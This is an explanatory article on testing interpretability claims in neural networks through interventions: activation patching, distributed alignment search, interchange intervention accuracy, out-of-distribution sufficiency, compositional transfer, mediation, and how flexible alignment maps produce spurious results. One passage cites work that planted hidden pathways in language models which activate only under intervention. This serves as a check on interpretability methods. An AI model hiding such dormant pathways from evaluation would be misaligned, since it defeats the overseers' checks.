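# Testing by intervention whether a representation found in a neural network is real: sufficiency outside the training distribution, transfer between compositions, and mediation

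## What a recovered representation is and why it has to be tested by intervention

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. These lists are the network's activations. The weights are the same for every input, so anything the network computes about a particular input must be somewhere in its activations.

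Interpretability researchers search a trained network's activations for patterns that stand for something a person can name, such as the subject of a sentence or whether two shapes match. A recovered representation is a direction, subspace or compact code that researchers have extracted from the activations and claim stands for some variable. Extracting one is fairly easy, but to show that the network relies on it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

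### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, this vector runs through every layer as a shared channel, the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the stream, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after any layer is a plain sum:

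stream after layer *n* = token's starting vector + everything the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to *n* have added

A head in layer 3 can therefore write something that an MLP in layer 20 reads, and no layer in between has to pass it on. The component that writes a representation is its producer, and the component that reads it is its consumer.

Researchers look for a variable along a direction rather than in a single neuron, which is one number in one of these lists. A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and in the residual stream no operation singles out the individual axes, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them. If *u* is a vector of length one and *h* is the activation vector, the product *u*·*h* measures how far *h* points along *u*, and the hypothesis is that this number tracks the variable. A subspace extends this to several directions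 at once. Barez and colleagues treat the assumption that concepts correspond to linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since there are well-documented nonlinear counterexamples.

### How researchers recover one

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a labelled variable from a network's activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using labels. Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word.

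A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The researcher then names an entry by looking at the text on which it is active. Distributed alignment search instead starts with a simple algorithm that the network might be following. It then learns a rotation of the activations under which swapping certain coordinates between runs has the effects that the algorithm predicts.

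A probe is optimised to predict labels, principal components to capture variance, and a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately from few nonzero entries. None of these objectives depends on what later layers do with the activations. Only distributed alignment search includes the network's downstream behaviour in its objective.

### Why decoding a variable does not show that the network uses it

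In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss a probe that predicts, from one layer of a language model, whether the model will refuse a request. The probe shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. It does not establish the common conclusion that the layer computes refusal, because the same correlation would appear if an earlier layer encoded some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal.

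Labels can also introduce confounds. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe predicts grammatical category well from a language model's activations, but it may be decoding word identity and getting the category right as a by-product.

Experiments have found examples of these problems. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 74% of trials in one condition, about 37 times the chance rate. The model had answered all of those trials wrongly, so the information was present but did not determine its answer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for relations between a concept and its parent category. A linear method could decode these relations from all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions it found often only weakly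 affected the model's word predictions.

A probe's accuracy can understate a representation's role as well as overstate it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested both in vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens covering the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer. A higher probe score therefore doesn't establish that the network uses the representation. "Amnesic probing", which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information a probe has identified and measures how much the network's performance suffers. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, this damage need not correlate with the probe's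 accuracy.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a stricter idea of representation from philosophy, with three requirements: the internal state carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first requirement. An intervention gives evidence on all three if it makes the state disagree with the actual input and checks whether the network makes the error that the false state would imply.

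### One interchange intervention, step by step

The standard experiment of this kind is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a donor input, replaces part of the base run's activations with the same part from the donor run, and lets the base run continue. The expected output depends on a high-level model, which is the simple algorithm with named variables that the network is claimed to implement.

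One example is a task that comparative psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning. The input is four shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). Humans and chimpanzees pass this test, but other primates have not been shown to. The natural algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, then R, whether the right pair matches, and answers True when L and R agree. Other algorithms, including one that stores the identity of the first shape and makes all the comparisons in the last step, give the same answers, so we cannot distinguish them by behaviour alone.

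Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough to trace by hand. Code a triangle as 1 and a square as 0. The first hidden layer has four units, which hold x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with every negative value set to zero. The first two units are therefore both zero exactly when the left pair matches, and the last two do the same for the right pair. Write *a* for the sum of the first two and *b* for the sum of the last two. The remaining layers compute |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*), again with negatives set to zero, and a final value of 0 means True. (The paper prints the two 0.99 weights without their minus sign, but the network solves the task only with it.)

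The base and donor below are a pair that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical treatment of these methods.

| Run | Shapes | L | R | First hidden layer | Final value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | △ △ △ □ | True | False | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Donor | □ △ △ △ | False | True | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | False |
| Base with the donor's first two units | △ △ △ □ | False | False | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | True |

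The claim under test is that the first two hidden units stand for L. The experiment goes as follows.

1. Set L in the algorithm to the value it has for the donor, False, and keep the base's R, which is also False. L and R now agree, so the algorithm predicts True.
2. Run the network on the donor and save its first two hidden units, 0 and 1.
3. Run the network on the base up to the first hidden layer, overwrite the first two units with the saved values, and leave the other two alone.
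4. Let the remaining layers run. The final value is 0, which means True, as predicted.

Both unaltered runs answer False, so the answer would still be False if the swap did nothing or if it carried over the donor's whole state. This pair of inputs therefore rules out both explanations for the changed answer. After the swap, the network answers wrongly for the shapes it is given, because its state represents the left pair as different when the pair matches. The swap produces, by design, the misrepresentation that the philosophical account requires.

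One success with a yes-or-no answer proves little, because a random guess would be right half the time. The full claim is that the match holds for every base, every donor and every variable. When it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies several formal versions of this definition. With three kinds of shape there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs of base and donor. Geiger and colleagues checked a slightly larger hand-built network by computer and found that the match was exact.

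Trained networks seldom match exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (number of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts) ÷ (number of swaps tried)

If the base and donor are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. When they differ, IIA is a stricter test, and a network with perfect behavioural accuracy can have imperfect IIA, as a post by the Stanford AI Lab points out. In the equality task, a swap into units that have no effect still counts as a success whenever the base and donor have the same value of L, because the algorithm then predicts no change. If the values match half the time, these units score 0.5, so that is the chance level.

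### Swapping a subspace

In the hand-built network each variable has its own units. Training gives no such guarantee, and a variable may lie along directions that cut across many neurons. The remedy is to rotate the activation vector into new coordinates, exchange the chosen coordinates, and rotate back. Let *b* and *d* now be the activation vectors of the base and donor runs at the same place in the network, *R* a rotation matrix, and *P* the matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The new activation is

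*R*⁻¹[(*I* − *P*)*Rb* + *PRd*]

The term (*I* − *P*)*Rb* is the part kept from the base, and *PRd* is the part taken from the donor. For a single unit vector *u*, the formula reduces to *b* + (*u*·*d* − *u*·*b*)*u*, which moves the base vector along *u* until its component in that direction equals the donor's, and leaves everything orthogonal to *u* unchanged.

A two-neuron example shows why the result can depend on the rotation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced distributed alignment search, describes a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The output is the sum of the two hidden values minus 1.8, and a positive output means True. If the base is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1), giving the base the donor's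 value of p should change the answer to True.

The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the donor. Replacing the base's first value with the donor's gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is False, so the claim seems to fail. Undoing the 20-degree rotation first turns the base into (0, 1) and the donor into (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the donor's now gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is True. The network did represent the variable, but in a rotated basis, so swapping a single neuron did not isolate it.

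In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search freezes the network and the algorithm and adjusts *R* by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The learned rotation and the choice of coordinates together form an alignment map, which specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer network they had trained to perfect accuracy on the equality task. For the algorithm with both L and R, IIA in the first hidden layer reached 1.00, against 0.73 for the best alignment that used unrotated neurons. IIA stayed near 0.5 for the algorithm that stores the first shape's identity. These results come from the same data the rotation was fitted on.

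A subspace can have a perfect score and still be mislabeled. The same paper fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. The search found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation inside that subspace isolated a word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. In the equality network, trying to split the L subspace in the same way did no better than chance, which is much better evidence that the network had computed "same" or "different" itself.

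The search can also mislead, because it selects whatever makes the swaps succeed. It raised IIA above chance even in untrained networks when their hidden layers were large enough, and a sufficiently flexible map can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A representation is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither property implies the other. People often confuse the two, and two small circuits illustrate the difference.

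If a component C responds only when both A and B are active, inserting A's active value into a run where both are off has no effect on C. Switching A off in a run where both are on stops the response, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If C responds when either A or B is active, inserting A is enough to produce the response, and removing A from a run where both are on changes nothing because B still activates C. Such redundancy occurs in language models, where "backup" attention heads become active when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup compensates for about 70% of the lost effect, so a removal experiment can make an important head look minor.

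Sufficiency can mislead because it is easier to show in later layers. In a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Inserting the neuron's value alone restores "Prize", because that value already includes the information the head copied. Similarly, copying the whole last layer's activations from one run into another always carries over the first run's answer, so it doesn't show how the network computed that answer.

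A swap in the equality task is mainly a sufficiency test. It shows that putting "different" into the supposed L subspace, with the rest of the base run intact, is enough to make the network behave as though the left pair differed. To test necessity, the researcher must remove the information, for example by replacing the subspace's values with their average over many inputs, and see whether performance collapses.

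### Three criteria, and why one does not give the others

High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the fitting distribution, the inputs used to find a representation, is reasonable initial evidence that the representation is real. Meeting three further requirements strengthens the claim. Out-of-distribution sufficiency requires that inserting the representation alone still produces the predicted behaviour on inputs outside the fitting distribution. Compositional transfer requires that a representation found with some operations still works when other operations, or new sequences of operations, act on it. Mediation requires that an upstream component's effect on a downstream one passes through the representation.

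*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the first criterion is needed. The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, to compute "(A and B) or C" from three yes-or-no conditions, and found a subspace that seemed to represent the final answer, with a middling IIA of about 0.78. They explained this score by sorting the inputs. The swaps worked well among inputs where "A and B" was false, because the final answer there is just C, so a subspace that tracks only C looks like one that tracks the answer. If the researchers had drawn their fitting distribution only from those inputs, the score would have been close to perfect, but the subspace would still not have represented the final answer.

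Success on new inputs does not guarantee transfer. A network might solve the equality task and also answer a second question, whether at least one pair matches. A subspace for L found on the equality task might work there on new shapes but fail to transfer, because the network uses a separate copy of L to answer the second question. Conversely, the network might use the same subspace for both questions, but that subspace might encode L only for the shapes the researcher used to find it.

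Mediation is distinct from both sufficiency and transfer. If later layers respond to a subspace, inserting values there will steer the output, even if the producer's influence reaches the output by another route in ordinary runs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical when whole components are patched. In one, A affects C through B, while in the other, A affects C directly and B reads from A and only boosts or dampens the signal. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which lets a change in one component reach only a single chosen target. A representation can also carry a producer's whole effect without being sufficient for the behaviour. In a circuit where C needs both A and B, everything that a producer upstream of A contributes may pass through A, but inserting A into a run where B is off will not produce the behaviour.

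## Stating the claim and building the test data

Each of the three criteria tests a specific claim, so the researcher has to write the claim down before intervening. In a small example, a prompt sets a register (a named slot for storing a number) to a value from 0 to 9, then gives the instruction "add 2", "double" or "is it even". The right answer is the resulting number for the first two instructions and yes or no for the third. Results do not wrap around at 10, so doubling 9 gives 18.

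### What to fix before the first test

Suppose a researcher has extracted a subspace from a language model and claims that it stands for the register's value. That leaves a good deal open. Before testing the claim, the researcher has to settle:

- which variable the subspace stands for (the value itself, rather than its parity or the digit printed in the prompt)
- which values the variable can take (0 to 9)
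- where in the network it sits (say, eight dimensions of the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token of the sentence that sets the register)
- which inputs the claim covers (say, English prompts that set a single register)
- what the network should output after each intervention

As in the equality task, the high-level model supplies the predicted output. Suppose the base prompt sets the register to 3 and contains the instruction to double it, while the donor prompt sets it to 7 and contains the instruction to add 2. Without intervention, the two runs should give 6 and 9. With the donor's value and the base's instruction, the high-level model gives 14, which neither run produces by itself.

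| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 14 | The subspace carried the value 7, and the rest of the network doubled it |
| 9 | The subspace carried the donor's finished answer |
| 6 | The network does not use what the subspace carried |
| Anything else | The swap disrupted the computation, or the claim is wrong in some other way |

The position of the swap matters because, in a standard language model, later text cannot change the vector of an earlier token. The donor run therefore cannot yet hold the answer 9 at the end of the sentence that sets the register. It can hold the answer at the end of the whole prompt, so a swap there may carry over the answer instead of the register's value.

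The instruction also sets the chance level. If the researcher pairs different values at random, four of the nine possible donors have the same parity as the base, so a subspace that has no effect scores 44% on "is it even". It scores zero on "double" and "add 2".

Before running distributed alignment search, the researcher also has to choose how many dimensions to assign to each variable and keep that number fixed during the search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls this number the intervention size.

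A good prediction also covers what should stay the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset around facts about cities, people and other entities. If a subspace holds only a city's continent, replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that people in Paris speak French. Each test item includes the expected answer, which is the donor's (here Tokyo's) if the prompt asks about the target attribute and the base's (Paris's) otherwise. A swap that changes all of Paris's attributes to Tokyo's therefore passes on continent but fails on language.

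The choice of donors can change what the experiment measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore fix the donor inputs for every base input in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One of their tasks has the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They point out that if the donor swaps in a random name, the experiment measures how the model picks Mary over a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

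The network also has to be able to do the task. In the same benchmark, GPT-2 Small answered only 6% of one set of four-option questions correctly, while two other models answered all of them correctly, so there is little point in looking for GPT-2 Small's method of answering them. Huang and colleagues generally keep only the items that the model answers correctly. This is sensible, but it limits the claim to those items, and the researcher should state this limit.

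Joshi and colleagues condense these decisions into a one-page checklist. Researchers use it to state the quantity they measured, the kind of evidence their method gives, the kind their claim needs, the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied, and the scope to which the claim is limited. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One recurring pattern was to state a finding from a single distribution as a general one. The exact share is uncertain, because when seven language models repeated the classification, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

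Committing early matters because a search with enough freedom usually finds something. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For the register, the obvious alternatives are that the subspace holds the parity, the printed digit or the finished answer.

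### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers use "out of distribution" for three situations, which call for different tests.

Inputs unlike the training data are useful only where the network still performs the task. If the network fails on them, a failed swap is not evidence about whether the researcher found the right subspace. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) considers only shifts that the original model can handle, and compares models with simplified versions of their own internals. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs but less well on new ones, where they often understated how well the original generalised. Because the original model still worked on the new inputs, the mismatch came from the simplification.

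Inputs can also differ from the fitting distribution and still be ordinary for the network. For example, a researcher might find the register subspace using English sentences and then test it on the line of code "r = 7". Geiger and colleagues worry that a network may realise a variable only on the narrow set of inputs used to locate it, and they expect this problem to matter more as search methods become powerful enough to overfit.

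Some evidence suggests that variables found on one set of inputs remain informative on another. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used such variables to predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. These predictions were more accurate than those from methods that ignored causal role. One set of unfamiliar inputs still asked whether a price lay between two numbers, but changed the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

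Finally, both prompts can be ordinary while the intervention creates an activation that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Choosing better prompts does not remove this problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, but interventions on the same prompts activated them.

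Researchers sometimes check for this by comparing altered activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Across ordinary trials, the middle 90% of pairs had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The altered activations' lengths were therefore within the natural range, but a similarity above 0.99 could still be below it, so that figure alone does not show that they stayed inside the range. Even staying inside it would not settle the matter, because on one of Liu and Chen's tasks, the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway.

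| What is unusual | Register example | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The input, compared with the network's training data | The prompt writes numbers in newly invented symbols | The network's own ability, which all three criteria presuppose |
| The input, compared with the fitting distribution | The subspace comes from English prompts and the test uses code, or a new instruction | Out-of-distribution sufficiency for new states and wordings; compositional transfer for new operations and sequences |
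| The activation, compared with natural ones | A swap combines the donor's "7" with traces of the base's "3" | A hazard in testing all three criteria |

A researcher can test mediation on the fitting distribution, without new inputs. Off-distribution activations are a particular problem for this test, though, because mediation is a claim about the route that information takes in ordinary runs. An intervention that produces such activations can switch on a pathway that ordinary runs never use.

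### Same answer now, different answer later

Three prompts for the register task show how a researcher can tell the register's value apart from things that merely go along with it.

| Prompt | "Is it even" | "Add 2" | "Double" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register holds 4 | yes | 6 | 8 |
| The register holds 6 | yes | 8 | 12 |
| Someone has stored six in the register | yes | 8 | 12 |

The prompts with 4 and 6 get the same answer to "is it even" but different answers to "double". A subspace that records only parity will pass any test that uses the first question but fail on the second. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, call this kind of pair a semantic collision. In their register example, two states return the same current value but give different results after an increment or a move.

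The two prompts with 6 are worded differently, but every instruction should give the same answer for both. Ma and colleagues call a set of such prompts a lexical anti-collision group. A subspace tied to the digit "6" or to one sentence pattern will fail on such a group.

The logic comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. In an automaton with no redundant states, for any two states, at least one continuation is accepted from one but not the other. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) derives two kinds of error from this. A model makes a compression error when it treats two sequences differently although they lead to the same state, and a distinction error when it fails to find the continuations that separate two different states. Two states may share most of their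 continuations, so a model that confuses them can still predict the next token well.

The choice of operations therefore limits the claim. Suppose "add 2" and "double" changed the register without producing any output, and the network only had to answer "is it even". Adding 2 preserves parity and doubling always gives an even number, so no sequence of these instructions would distinguish 4 from 6. The experiment could show that the network tracks the register's parity, but not that it tracks the value. Ma and colleagues accept the same limit and restrict their claim to the operations they tested. Adding operations can reveal differences between states that looked equivalent, but it cannot remove differences already found.

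They also checked whether surface cues were enough to identify the states. Probes that relied on surface form scored roughly 76–88%. After they replaced the symbols at random, the scores fell to about 25–34%, close to the baseline from their lexical control.

### Storing the state before drawing the operation

Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model keeps one compact state that many later operations can use. They built their data from what they call forkable episodes:

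1. A generator creates a structured state, such as the contents of several registers.
2. It writes that state out as a prefix, without revealing what the model will have to do with it.
3. The model reads the prefix, and the researchers store its activation at a chosen layer and token position.
4. Only then do they draw an operation, add it to the prefix, and record the model's probabilities for what comes next. They repeat this step with other operations from the same starting point.

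The set of recorded distributions is the state's "future signature", and two states count as equivalent when their signatures are close enough. The signature records what the model does, even when the model is wrong. If the model doubles 7 and gets 15, that error is part of the signature.

The order of the steps prevents the model from computing the answer before the question appears. If the prefix revealed that the question would be "is it even", the model could work out the parity while reading the prefix, and the stored activation would hold an answer instead of a reusable value. Since later tokens cannot affect activations at earlier ones, the operation can leak only through the prefix, for example if one template or prompt length is always paired with one kind of question. The paper recommends checking that the prefix is identical, byte for byte, in every branch of an episode.

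The main data come from three task families. In the relation family, the state is a graph of relations, which the model must query, compare, invert or combine. The program family uses registers, which the model must update, copy or verify. The proof family uses premises and rules, and the model must judge what follows from them. The three families together contain 10,600 training, 2,280 validation and 3,020 test episodes. The researchers ran the full analysis on two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B.

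All branches of one episode stay in the same split. Otherwise a researcher could fit a representation on "the register holds 7, add 2" and test it on "the register holds 7, double", where the stored activation is the same. A representation that had memorised that activation would then appear to generalise.

The toy register task has only ten states, so randomly splitting the prompts would put every value in both the training and test data. The researcher can instead hold out some values entirely, or add other registers and details so that each episode has its own state. *RAVEL*, by Huang and colleagues, handles a similar problem with two settings, each with a 50/25/25 split. One holds out entities and keeps the prompt templates, and the other holds out templates and keeps the entities, so a failure points to whichever was held out.

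### What each held-out set rules out

Ma and colleagues use 16 operations per family to find the representation and hold out four. They also hold out sequences of two or three operations, two of their six template families, and, in a separate test, a whole task family.

| Held out | Register version | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Four operations per family | Fit with "add 2" and "is it even", test with "double" | Storing what the known operations need instead of the state |
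| Two- and three-step sequences | Test with "add 2, then double" | Handling each operation separately, with no state that a further step can use |
| Two template families | Test with sentence patterns absent from the fitting data | Relying on wording or layout |
| One task family | Fit on relations and proofs, test on registers | Relying on features peculiar to one kind of state |

A held-out operation is a stronger test the more it differs from the training operations. The 16 training operations cover six broad types, including querying, comparing and inverting. If a researcher has fitted a subspace with "add 2", then "add 3" is a mild test and "double" is a harder one. Sequences are useful tests because the order of operations can matter. Starting from 3, "add 2, then double" gives 10, while "double, then add 2" gives 8. A representation that holds the right number but cannot support the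 second step will fail on sequences even if it passes on each operation alone.

Leaving out a family is the hardest of the four tests because both the kind of state and the operations on it change. The researchers fit the representation on two families and test it on the third without refitting, leaving out each family in turn. A failure is hard to interpret because it could come from the new states, the new operations or both. Even success would not show that the representation works in ordinary conversation, since all three families come from structured generators.

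### Choosing settings on validation data

A researcher usually has to try several layers, token positions and ranks (the number of dimensions in the subspace). Choosing the combination that scores best on the test data inflates the reported score, even if each measurement is accurate.

Suppose a model has 28 layers, none of which holds the variable, and the chance score is 0.5. With 100 swaps per layer, each score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores were independent, the best of the 28 would average about 0.60. In practice, neighbouring layers are similar, which would make the best score less inflated, but trying several ranks at each layer would inflate it more. On fresh data, that layer would score around 0.5.

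The remedy is to fit the representation on training data, choose the settings on validation data, freeze them, and only then run the test. Ma and colleagues chose layer 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers in this way. Layers from about 16 to 23 also work well, which is reassuring because a lucky score is more likely to be an isolated peak. The held-out operations and templates have to stay out of the validation data as well, because an operation such as "double" is no longer new once a researcher has used it to choose the layer.

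Researchers also need to set their thresholds before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any representation can pass. A threshold might be the largest acceptable difference between the model's original answers and its answers from the recovered code, or the smallest effect that counts as a connection between two components. Ma and colleagues set a separate limit on distortion for each task family before testing, so that a good average could not hide a failure on the hardest family.

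Mueller and colleagues go further and keep one test set private. Researchers submit the locations and features they have found, and the benchmark scores them on this set. For the sentence about Mary and John, the private set uses names and objects that are not in the public data.

After running the test with the frozen settings, a researcher can repeat it with other layers, ranks or thresholds. This is a good way to find out how fragile the result is, provided that the researcher reports the repeats as secondary and keeps the original result as the main one.

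## How flexible the alignment map may be

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and reflections as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. The same function, run in reverse, has to turn the swapped coordinates back into activations, so a complicated enough function can do part of the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

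### A map that does the network's work

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the equality task that illustrates this. It has two internal units. One stores L, whether the left pair matches. The other computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, and the output copies it. No unit stores R, whether the right pair matches.

A researcher can still "find" R. The answer is True exactly when L and R agree, so R is True exactly when L and the answer agree. A map that keeps L and replaces the answer with "L equals the answer" therefore produces the coordinates L and R, and it is reversible. Here is one swap of L:

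| | L | Answer unit | R, according to the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base △ △ △ △ | True | True | True |
| Donor □ △ △ △ | False | False | True |
| Base with the donor's L | False | False | True |

In the last row, the map runs in reverse. It takes L = False from the donor and R = True from the base, compares them, and writes False into the answer unit. The circuit outputs False, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap succeeds in the same way, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is perfect.

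However, the map compared L and R, and the circuit only copied the result. If the researcher overwrites the L unit without using the map, the output does not change, because no later part of the circuit reads that unit. No rotation of the two units could produce these results, because comparing two yes-or-no values is not a linear operation.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a general version of this. If the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers the usual kind of swap, in which the inserted values come from runs on real inputs. In plain words, the assumptions are:

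1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector from which the remaining layers give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
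5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability one, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in a language model whose final layer is too narrow to make every token the top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice. None of the assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

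The proof builds something like a look-up table. It gives every input its own code number and uses a map that writes that number into every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, which is enough to work out L, R or any other variable.

Suppose the base △ △ △ △ has code 17 and the donor □ □ △ □ has code 42. With one coordinate for the variable under test and one extra coordinate, the base becomes (17, 17) and the donor (42, 42). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the donor's gives (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this mixed pair, so we are free to choose which activation it represents in the proof.

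The choice depends on the algorithm. If the variable is L, the algorithm predicts True, because L is True in the donor and the base's right pair matches. The proof then assigns (42, 17) to an unused activation from which the remaining layers output True. If the variable is the identity of the first shape, the swap amounts to presenting □ △ △ △, so the algorithm predicts False and the proof picks an activation that leads to False. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because a tiny change to an activation doesn't change the output, there are enough of them for every mixed pair to have its own. In a deeper network, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

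The network's only contribution to these successes is that its later layers can give each answer. The map does everything else.

The theorem has two practical limits. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so a single coordinate in a real network could not hold a separate code for every sentence. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited amount of data.

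### Training flexible maps

The same paper tests whether such maps can be learned, using three kinds. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so the search is for the best individual neurons. The orthogonal map is the rotation used in distributed alignment search. The most flexible map is a reversible network, a multi-layer neural network in which each layer has an exact inverse.

On the equality task, the researchers trained a small network with three hidden layers to over 99% accuracy. IIA for L and R fell substantially in the third hidden layer with the orthogonal map, but was close to perfect in every layer with a ten-layer reversible network as the map. The drop with the orthogonal map therefore does not show that the network had finished using L and R by the third layer.

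The researchers then tested untrained networks, whose weights were still random. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first hidden layer in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The theorem does not predict this result, because an untrained network does not solve the task and so violates the fifth assumption. The problem is therefore wider in practice than the theorem implies, since the map can supply an ability that the network lacks.

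Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Researchers trained one network to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for whether a pair of inputs matches. They trained another to compute "q and (p or r)", which gives the same answers through different intermediate values. In the second layer, the correct algorithm scored perfectly in both networks under the orthogonal map, while the wrong one scored only about 0.75 and 0.65. Under the reversible map, both algorithms scored perfectly or nearly so. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the results on untrained networks, because a researcher relying on the reversible map would have credited a working network with the wrong algorithm.

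Flexible maps failed on the algorithm that stores the identity of the first shape. IIA stayed around 50% with all three maps, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. When the researchers fitted the reversible network to only 1,000 swaps, it memorised them and scored over 0.99, but when they fitted it to 1.28 million, it scored no more than 0.55 even on those swaps.

The information about the first shape did seem to be present, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs gave the same activations. But the trained network gave some inputs very similar activations. In the third hidden layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same L and R were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in L or R. The researchers suspect that the reversible network had too little capacity to separate activations this close together.

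They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification, as in the earlier sentence about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the giver is named first. Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task, yet IIA was perfect for untrained models of all four sizes when the map was a reversible network.

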